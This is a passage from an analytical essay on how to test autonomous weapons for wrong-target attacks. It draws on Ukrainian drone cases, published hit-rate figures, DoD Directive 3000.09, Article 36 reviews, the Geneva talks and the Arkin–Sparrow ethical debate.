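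There is less public evidence of drones that choose their own targets. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that around mid-2024, ten drones with no radio link searched for and attacked Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed this. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing target-selecting systems in Crimea.

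The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

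Ukrainian investigators found that drones of this type had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. A drone could use a camera and computer just to find its way to a fixed point, so the better evidence that these drones chose targets is their code, which the investigators say listed the kinds of object they would recognise and attack. The investigators believe an operator sent the drone to the station, where the software was to pick out propane tanks. Ukrainian officials and experts supplied nearly all this evidence, and the Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

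In this attack, the drone failed to steer around a building and exploded short of the tanks. If the operator had declared the tanks a target, the software selected the right target and the drone missed it, so this would not count as a false attack by the software. Whatever the operator had declared, whether the station was a lawful target under the law of war depends on what it contributed to military action and on the military advantage of destroying it. Better recognition software would not have settled that question, just as it would not have corrected the record of the school in Minab.

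### What the published figures measure

The most widely quoted figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews. It found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need five to ten drones per success without the software and fewer than two with it.

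The size of the gain depends on the hit rate assumed for manually flown drones. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put that rate at 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rate of 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high, less than the three to four times that CSIS reports.

| Published figure | What it measures | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20%, rising to 70–80% | Successful attacks without and with autonomous navigation | CSIS, from interviews |
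| 30–50% | Hits by manually flown drones | Unnamed official, in GZERO Media |
| Over 70% | Direct hits by the Bumblebee | Sales pamphlet, in DroneXL |
| Up to 95% | Success of AI-assisted drones that intercept other aircraft | UNITED24 Media |
| About 90 cm | Precision of ZIR, a guidance kit for strike drones | CSIS, in a profile of the maker |

The percentages are all hit rates, and the last figure measures aim. None of these sources counts the civilians, surrendering soldiers or wrong types of vehicle that the drones encountered. No army or manufacturer appears to have published a false-attack rate for any of these drones. A hit rate of 80% is therefore compatible with almost any share of attacks on wrong targets.

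Even a "hit" can mean different things. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expect the drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. In one attack described in the AI Incident Database, a Bumblebee exploded against the outer wall of a warehouse that Russian soldiers were using. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed them, but a Ukrainian soldier said the Russians would now have to move.

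The ZIR software recognises infantry, artillery and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans. Recognising civilian vehicles is militarily useful because soldiers often travel in them. But if testers scored the software only on identifying vehicles correctly, even a perfect score would not show whether it avoids attacking families.

The ten-drone test near Bakhmut provides even less evidence. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. If that means three attacks, all on targets, the zero-error formula gives an upper limit of 63% for the wrong-target share. Kokhanovskyy also said of the drones, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is literally true, their false-attack rate was close to 100%, and if they hit no civilians, it was because none were there.

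### When the other side studies the device

Two of the six collared cats at Arid Recovery seemed to avoid the traps, and Moseby and colleagues think this may have been because people had caught and handled them. Soldiers, unlike cats, can disguise themselves as civilians, set out decoys and take captured weapons apart to see how they work, so a trial of Felixers on cats cannot test the effect of these tactics. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage, which CSIS says confuse both software and human operators. Ukrainian experts learned what kinds of object the Russian drones were programmed to detect by reading the drones' unencrypted code.

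The law lets armies use decoys and camouflage, but it forbids fighters from posing as civilians or faking surrender to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Civilians keep their legal protection even if fighters break that rule. Testers should therefore report attacks on decoys separately from attacks on civilians. An attack on an inflatable tank wastes the drone, much as hares could use up a Felixer's cartridges, but it need not endanger anyone.

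The mix of non-targets in the wildlife trials varied with place and season, but in a war the enemy can change it on purpose.

Suppose a weapon always attacks one unusual kind of harmless object, which makes up one in 10,000 non-target encounters in peacetime. A trial of 3,000 independent encounters has a 74% chance of never including this object. If it doesn't appear and the weapon makes no other errors, the testers can correctly report, with 95% confidence, that the false-attack rate for peacetime traffic is below 0.1%. If an enemy then discovers the weakness and makes the object one in five of the non-targets, the false-attack rate will rise to about 20% with no change to the software.

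An enemy can also put civilians in more danger by changing only its own vehicles. Suppose a weapon encounters 100 enemy vehicles and 900 civilian ones, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-attack rate of 0.5%. The table shows what might happen if the enemy replaces half of its vehicles with ones that the software classifies as civilian, and the army using the weapon then loosens the settings to recover the lost hits.

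| Stage | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Wrong-target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 80 | 4.5 | 5% |
| Half of the enemy switch vehicles | 40 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Army restores the hit rate, and the false-attack rate rises to 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |

Civilians who expect an attack also change their behaviour. In the city of Kherson, where Russian drone pilots have attacked civilians, some residents carry pocket drone detectors, and workers have hung nets over roads. People may run between buildings, hide under trees or drive fast without lights. Software trained on footage of soldiers under fire may flag those movements as suspicious, and a trial among relaxed pedestrians would not reveal this problem.

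CSIS notes that AI can detect some decoys that fool people, but only if developers keep updating the software with new data from the battlefield. CSIS gives no error rates from before or after these updates. Ukrainian companies build small models so that they can retrain them quickly. That helps them keep up with the enemy, but each new version could make different mistakes, and there may be no time to repeat a long trial before the next version comes out.

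### Testers who play the enemy

In red-team testing, some testers play the enemy and try to make the system fail. Paul Scharre describes an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with the US research agency DARPA spent six days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. They moved in ways unlike those in the training data.

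A trial on the sixth day, with the Marines walking normally, would probably have given a high detection rate. The robot missed all eight people who tried to evade it, so the upper 95% limit on its detection rate against such people was about 31%. The exercise measured missed targets, but a red team can also test for mistaken attacks by searching for ordinary civilian clothing, loads and movements that the software misclassifies as military.

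The red team should have a copy of the device and its code, since a real enemy will probably capture one. The team's report should state how long it had, how many ideas it tried and how many worked. These figures show which weaknesses exist and how much effort it took to find them, but they can't be converted into a false-attack rate because the team deliberately chose difficult cases.

Failing to find a weakness is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose each idea for finding one has an independent 1% chance of working. A team that tries 50 ideas has a 61% chance of finding nothing, while an enemy army that tries 1,000 is almost certain to find something. The enemy also has more time and gets immediate feedback from each attack that fails.

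After developers fix the weaknesses a red team has found, they should bring in new people for the next round. The first team is likely to return to its earlier ideas, so a clean result from the same people might show only that the fixes worked.

### Surrender in the last few seconds

A soldier can become a protected person by surrendering after a drone locks on but before it hits. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The ZIR kit can operate by itself for up to three kilometres, which at that speed would take nearly two minutes and give a soldier ample time to surrender.

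Soldiers have surrendered to drones for decades. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Failaka Island, off Kuwait, surrendered to an unarmed drone that the US Navy was using to direct a battleship's guns. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to Ukrainian lines, reportedly under fire from his own side. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. Another Russian prisoner, quoted by CSIS, said he saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered.

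In all three incidents, people were watching the video and could hold their fire. If a drone has no radio link, as in the reported test near Bakhmut, nobody can see the gesture or call off the attack, so the drone itself would have to recognise the surrender and stop.

An ordinary trial could miss this problem completely, because it scores the decision to attack, which was correct when the drone made it. Testers need another measure. Let s be the share of attacked fighters who surrender or become incapacitated between lock-on and impact, and let a be the share of those cases in which the drone breaks off. Then

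attacks that end on a newly protected person = s × (1 − a)

as a share of all attacks that began on fighters. If 2% of the fighters surrender or collapse in that interval and the drone never breaks off, one attack in 50 will hit someone who had become protected, even if the drone identified every fighter correctly. Testers should measure a separately for different amounts of warning, since a drone that can turn away with ten seconds left may be unable to do so with two.

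It is harder to test whether a drone can recognise a wounded soldier than a surrendering one. A man lying still may be dead, unconscious, hiding or aiming a rifle. Under Article 41, people who are wounded or have surrendered lose their protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The soldier near Bakhmut was moving across a battlefield under fire, and from above he could have looked like he was trying to escape.

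Testers could have several military lawyers and medics independently judge the same video clips. If the reviewers disagree about a clip, it has no reliable ground truth. The testers should report the number of such clips, because dropping them would make the software look better at the decisions people find hardest.

### Substitutes for a trial behind enemy lines

Disarmed trials work for Felixers because an unarmed box doesn't harm bettongs. An unarmed drone over an occupied town can still get people hurt. The people below can't know that it carries no explosive, and some may run into the road or into gunfire to get away. They have not agreed to take part, and the testers could not safely ask them. Soldiers may also shoot at the drone over people's heads.

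The results would also be poor, because testers would have no observers on the ground to establish who was a civilian. If a drone crashed, the enemy would get a copy of the software. Testers have four main substitutes, and each leaves out something important.

Actors give the best ground truth because the testers know what role each person is playing. Testers can safely stage surrenders, farm work or the evacuation of casualties if the drone is unarmed and keeps a safe distance. But actors aren't afraid for their lives, and the same few people tend to appear repeatedly. Repeat surrenders by one actor may add as little information as repeat passes by one bird at Arid Recovery. So even if the drone breaks off in all 600 surrenders staged by 30 actors, the upper limit on its failure rate could be about 10% instead of 0.5%.

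Simulation is cheap enough to produce millions of encounters, including rare ones such as a soldier who collapses two seconds before impact. But the simulated people behave as the programmers expect, and if the same company builds the weapon and the simulator, it may leave the same situation out of both. Testers can check part of the simulator's accuracy by staging a few hundred encounters with actors, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the error rates. A close match would support using the simulator for similar cases. It would provide little evidence of how accurately the simulator represents a crowd fleeing an artillery attack, which nobody can stage realistically.

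Recorded footage shows real people in real danger, including some in enemy-held territory. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to a library for training military AI, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Watching all of it would take one person 62,500 eight-hour days, but a random 1% would take 625, which a team could manage. The testers would have to keep their sample from the developers, because software can do well on footage it was trained on.

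The people in a recording can't react to the weapon being tested. The video also follows the original pilot's route, but a self-guiding drone might have approached from another side and seen something else. In many clips, nobody will know whether a man on a motorcycle was a soldier. The most useful clips are those where someone later found out, for example because the man surrendered and the army identified him.

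**Monitoring after fielding** is the only one of the four that records the weapon's own decisions against real opponents who are responding to it. But it reveals some mistakes only after they have killed people. Drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, according to Small Wars Journal, and any recorder on board is likely to be destroyed or captured. Investigators would have to work from bodies and wreckage, like the trappers who count M-44 carcasses, and could at best estimate the share of wrong targets.

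A second drone could provide some of the missing evidence. During the Bumblebee attack on the warehouse, another drone filmed the impact. An army could send an observer drone on a random one in ten missions and have reviewers from outside the unit judge the video. After 1,000 attacks it would have about 100 recordings, and if none showed a mistake, the upper limit on the wrong-target share would be about 3%. The observer could also film people the weapon did not attack, which would help testers begin to estimate the missing false-attack rate. But jamming would interrupt some of the recordings, probably most often where the attacking drone had also lost contact with its operator.

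## What the rules on weapons testing require, and whether any score could be enough

The United States has published unusually detailed rules for testing autonomous weapons in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets out how the armed forces must test these weapons and which ones need approval from senior officials, but, as Lawfare points out, it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

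### The testing duties in Directive 3000.09

Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must either stop or get instructions from an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. These requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has chosen, but not mines.

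Besides broken parts, the directive counts operators' mistakes, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations among failures, so the Patriot attack on the Tornado would probably qualify on several grounds. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but the directive gives no figure for those levels. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the Pentagon may have set numbers for particular weapons without publishing them.

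The directive defines an unintended attack as one on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. That clearly covers a drone that switches from a tank to a tractor. The definition fits the strike on the school in Minab less well, because American forces apparently hit the building they meant to hit. Testers could follow the directive closely without ever checking whether the target list was right.

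Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. The first group checks that the design takes account of risks to non-targets. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this approval if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. Patriot would probably be exempt, although the Army would still have to test it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers (listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

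### Testing again after a change

After the first round of operational testing, the armed forces must keep collecting data, test any later changes to the weapon, and watch for changes in where and how soldiers use it. Senior officials must review the weapon again if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those they approved. These requirements address context shift directly, but officials must judge what counts as "substantially" different, and they could reasonably decide either way about a weapon that moves from desert to farmland.

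The directive also requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly when it misbehaves. As with the drones in Ukraine, fast updates leave less time to test each version. If a version lasts two weeks and testers can stage 200 independent encounters with tractors in that time, a test with no false attacks would show only that the version's false-attack rate for tractors is below about 1.5%.

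Engineers can partly solve this by saving the sensor data from every earlier test and running it through the new software. If the new version makes the same decision in all 10,000 saved encounters, most of the old evidence still applies. If it changes 50 decisions, reviewers can look at each one. This works for recognition errors, but saved data can't show how people would have reacted if the new version had flown a different route.

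Weapons that keep learning during use are even harder to test. Lundgren and Wood think they almost certainly can't go through the testing that armies require before fielding a weapon. Two drones that left the factory with identical software could behave differently after a week at the front, and nobody would have tested either of the new versions.

### Whether the 2023 text still applies

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions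 Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Lundgren and Wood still cited the 2023 directive as the American definition in a draft dated 3 November. That directive probably still applies, but it could change at any time.

Congress may make parts of the directive harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and specify testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses would be especially useful because they are probably much more common than mistaken attacks, so a rise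 in them could reveal a problem before anyone dies.

### The Pentagon's test office after the cuts

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks weapons tests independently of the services that want to buy the weapons. The office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff.

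Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, says the testing office was cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also shows 30 posts after the cuts but only 89 before, so it may leave some out. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026. During the same reorganisation, the list of programmes the testing office oversees shrank from 265 to 173. On Warren's figures, the testing office went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six.

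GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, told USNI News that about 30 people would not be enough to carry out its duties, CBS News reports.

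Weapons on the Pentagon's fast track get the least oversight. In February 2026 the Pentagon's test office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directive requires realistic testing whichever route a weapon takes, so the services still have to test the other 95 or so. But for those programmes, the service that wants the weapon can also decide how hard the test should be. The Senate bill would make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

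### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and another review before fielding.

The article does not specify what evidence the reviewers need. In a 2006 guide, the Red Cross does not set a pass mark, but advises them to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates, and whether the weapon's foreseeable effects can be limited to the target.

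The protocol prohibits weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Few weapons are too inaccurate to meet this standard anywhere, and Wood argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons. On that view, a reviewer might approve an autonomous weapon for use against warships on the open sea but forbid its use near a harbour.

To draw that line, the reviewer needs a separate error rate for each setting, since an average could hide the danger near the harbour, as the Felixer's average hid the danger to Tasmanian devils. Lawyers who carry out these reviews should therefore be involved before the trial, when they can still ask for tests at the harbour.

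Article 36 is a weak check on a state that wants its weapon approved. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, and only a minority of states are known to carry out reviews regularly. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use. If soldiers later use it in towns, the original approval may have little bearing on that use, even though nobody has altered the weapon.

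### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The latest group of experts finished its work on 5 September 2026 with an agreed text. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down", but adds that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules. The ICRC also wants binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

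On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

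The news reports of the two meetings describe a definition and a timetable, but no standard for testing. In 2019, states in the same forum adopted 11 guiding principles, which call for risk assessments during the testing of new weapons and repeat the duty to carry out legal reviews. The principles set no error rates or minimum number of trials, and they impose no duty to publish. The experts now have a chance to add some of these requirements, but a rule that needs broad agreement among military powers is more likely to require "rigorous testing" than a particular result.

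### How the cat-trap rule compares

The Felixer's rule is much shorter than Directive 3000.09, but a land manager can tell from it whether the device has failed.

| | Felixer in Australia | Directive 3000.09 | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | 0.5% of non-targets | None published | None |
| Trial at each site | At least two weeks unarmed | Realistic tests, but not at each place of use | None |
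| Repeat after a change | New trial at each new site | New tests after changes, and a new senior review if they are substantial | New review for a new weapon, which many states take to include major modifications |
| Published results | Biologists have published several trials | The test office reports every year, but officials keep the senior reviews private | No duty to publish |
| Independent tester | Usually the operator, with an outside assessor in Western Australia | The services test, and a separate office oversees some programmes | Each state reviews its own weapons |

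The weapons rules are stricter in some ways. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an opponent who adapts, which cat traps hardly need, and it covers software changes in more detail. American law also restricts contractors' role in operational tests, whereas Felixer operators usually test their own devices.

Outsiders have little way of knowing whether the Pentagon follows its rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the risks and asks for more transparency. The Pentagon has a fair reason to withhold some details, because an enemy could exploit a list of objects that confuse a weapon. But it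 could still publish results for each broad type of bystander without explaining how to cause errors.

### Numbers in the rules for mines and cluster bombs

Some weapons rules do set numerical limits on failure. Amended Protocol II (1996), part of the convention under which the Geneva talks are held, covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. It allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017.

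These numbers limit how many weapons remain dangerous after an attack, but no weapons rule appears to limit how often a weapon attacks the wrong person or object.

A limit on duds is easier to set, because whether a fuse works doesn't depend on who is nearby. Testers can fire several hundred bomblets at a range and count the ones that fail, but the results can still mislead. The Israeli M85 bomblet had a self-destruct mechanism and a reported failure rate of about 1% in tests, but investigators for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, estimated in 2007 that about 10% had failed in southern Lebanon. If a simple fuse can fail ten times as often in war as at a test range, armies should expect at least as much trouble with software that has to recognise people.

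### The case for a limit, and the case against

A numerical limit is useful mainly because a weapon can fail it. Officials who have spent years on a project can usually persuade themselves that its errors are acceptable if nobody defined "acceptable" beforehand. Moseby and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their pass marks before they tested the Felixer, although one mark was too lenient. A published limit would also let rival manufacturers, allied armies and critics judge a weapon by the same standard.

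One objection is that a limit would permit a known rate of civilian deaths. If the limit were one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters, a government could say that each victim fell within it. Supporters can point to aviation, where designers of large airliners must show that a catastrophic system failure is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. That standard doesn't excuse crashes, and investigators still look into every accident. But passengers choose to fly and benefit from the flight, while civilians under an armed drone usually haven't chosen the risk and don't benefit from it. If states adopt a limit, they should require a weapon to meet it before they field the weapon. They should also keep the duty to investigate each wrong attack and to reduce the rate further where they can.

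Another objection is that the right rate depends on the circumstances. This is a good argument against a universal limit like the Felixer's 0.5%. It doesn't rule out setting a limit for each type of mission. If K is the largest number of wrong attacks that a commander may expect per mission, and n is the number of non-target encounters expected, then

highest acceptable false-attack rate = K / n

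The table uses a hypothetical K of 0.1, or one wrong attack per ten missions. The last column gives the number of independent, error-free encounters testers would need in order to show with 95% confidence that the weapon meets the limit.

| Mission | Non-target encounters expected | Highest acceptable false-attack rate | Error-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day over open sea | 20 | 0.5% | About 600 |
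| One hour over a country road | 400 | 0.025% | About 12,000 |
| One day over a main road | 10,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A few months of testing might be enough for the mission at sea. Nobody is likely to stage 300,000 independent encounters, so an army that took the limit seriously would have to keep the weapon away from the main road or leave the decision to attack with a person. Commanders can also reduce n by restricting where and for how long the weapon is active. The formula doesn't determine K, which depends on how important the targets are and whether a safer method is available.

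The hardest objection is that the law judges each attack separately. Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. A commander who knows that a convoy of refugees on tractors is approaching can't rely on a low average error rate from tests with ordinary traffic. A good score therefore can't make an attack lawful, but it matters to the legal judgement. Without a measured error rate, a commander has little basis for estimating civilian harm or judging whether another weapon would cause less.

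### Whether a soldier is the right comparison

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, summarises his reasons. A robot can take more risk to be sure of its target because its survival matters less. It may have better sensors, combine information faster and avoid some of the biases that affect people. It also doesn't feel the fear or anger that leads some soldiers to commit crimes. Arkin therefore thinks autonomous weapons should be judged against how human soldiers actually behave.

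That standard is difficult to apply because armies have very little data on human error. In the 1991 Gulf War, 35 of the 148 Americans killed in action (24%) died from their own side's fire, but that is a share of deaths, not an error rate. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property. Arkin has used this survey to support his case, but it is evidence of misconduct and is little help in estimating how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. Armies don't routinely record how many civilians their soldiers looked at and spared, so nobody can calculate a false-attack rate for soldiers.

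People can misread correct information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Navy investigators found that the ship's computer had shown the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crew believed it. These cases don't show which kind of error is more common.

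Testers could get better data by showing soldiers and software the same recorded encounters. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with civilians, the soldiers would have fired in 60 and the software in 40, and that both totals include the same ten encounters. Statisticians would compare the 50 mistakes that only the soldiers made with the 30 that only the software made. If the two were equally prone to error, a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The software would probably be better on average at this task, but it would also have attacked 30 civilians whom the soldiers recognised.

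The soldiers in such a study should have the information and time they would have in combat, because comparing the software with a relaxed person who has a clear screen and a minute to think doesn't show how it compares with a frightened person who has two seconds. Researchers should also test a person working with the software, since an army could use the two together.

A lower error rate per encounter could still lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 0.2% of the civilians they encounter and a machine wrongly attacks 0.1%. If the machine is cheap enough for an army to search more places and encounter ten times as many civilians, it will wrongly attack five times as many. Software errors can also happen all at once. A faulty update could make every drone in an army attack the same kind of vehicle on the same morning, whereas one confused soldier endangers only the people nearby.

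### Whether better accuracy would answer the critics

Sparrow accepts more of Arkin's case than most critics do. He argues that robots will struggle where an object's meaning depends on its context. In some countries, for example, many civilians carry guns as a matter of honour, and children may climb on an old tank in a playground. But he agrees that identifying targets is much easier in restricted settings, and that objections about accuracy don't show that autonomous weapons are inherently incapable of distinction.

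Recognition software has become much better since Sparrow wrote, so his worry that a robot might confuse a rifle with an umbrella is less serious now. Newer AI models can also reason about context. Testers can at least begin to measure whether they do it well enough in a war, for example by including armed shepherds and playground tanks in a trial.

Wood replies to the critics that an army can also avoid the hard cases. If a weapon can't recognise wounded soldiers, for instance, its users can restrict it to attacking enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. A weapon that attacks only artillery as it fires would nearly meet this condition, since somebody must be operating the gun. Such a limit can protect people better than a high score for recognising wounds, as long as the weapon's users can't easily switch the limit off.

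Sparrow's deeper objection to Arkin applies even if machines do make fewer mistakes. He thinks Arkin's argument depends on judging actions by their consequences, which is a controversial approach to ethics. Many people believe that some ways of treating a person are wrong even if they reduce the total number of deaths. Arkin's supporters could answer that civilians would themselves choose to face the more accurate weapon. Sparrow thinks this appeal to consent ultimately relies on judging by consequences too. It is still a serious reply, because a family living near a battlefield has a strong interest in facing whichever weapon is less likely to kill them.

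The objection about respect draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war an attacker must treat an enemy as a person. He argued that hostility towards someone has to be a response to something about that person, such as the fact that they are fighting. Sparrow infers that distinction depends partly on the relationship between the attacker and the person attacked. A robot can't have that relationship with anyone, so killing by a robot fails to respect the humanity of its victims, including lawful targets.

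Sparrow admits that this argument is much weaker if the robot is only a tool with which a commander kills. An artillery crew rarely knows whom its shells will hit, yet few people think that artillery is disrespectful in itself. He then relies on the idea that respect depends partly on convention, and that using robots to kill people may express contempt for them. The law already forbids soldiers to mutilate the dead for a similar reason. Sparrow concludes that these grounds are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. People who reject the convention will probably be unconvinced, and no field trial could settle the disagreement.

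Human Rights Watch's main concern is judgement. Its *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) objects to weapons that operate without meaningful human control, because the machine would then determine where, when or against what to use force. The Pentagon answers that its directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise when deciding where and when to activate one. This answer is more convincing for a missile interceptor that is active for a minute than for a drone that searches a district all night. Testers can measure part of the difference by recording the time between the last human decision and each attack, and how often the situation on the ground changes in between, but they can't determine how much delay is morally acceptable.

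Testing can most directly address the ICRC's objection about predictability. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A low average error rate doesn't meet this concern, since a weapon could work well in nine towns and fail badly in the tenth. Testers could ask the developers to predict the weapon's false-attack rate in each of ten new places, with a 90% range for each, before any trial there. If the predictions are sound, about nine of the ten results should fall within their ranges, though small samples will add some scatter. If only five do, the developers don't understand the weapon well enough to tell a commander what it will do in the next town, even if its average error rate is excellent.
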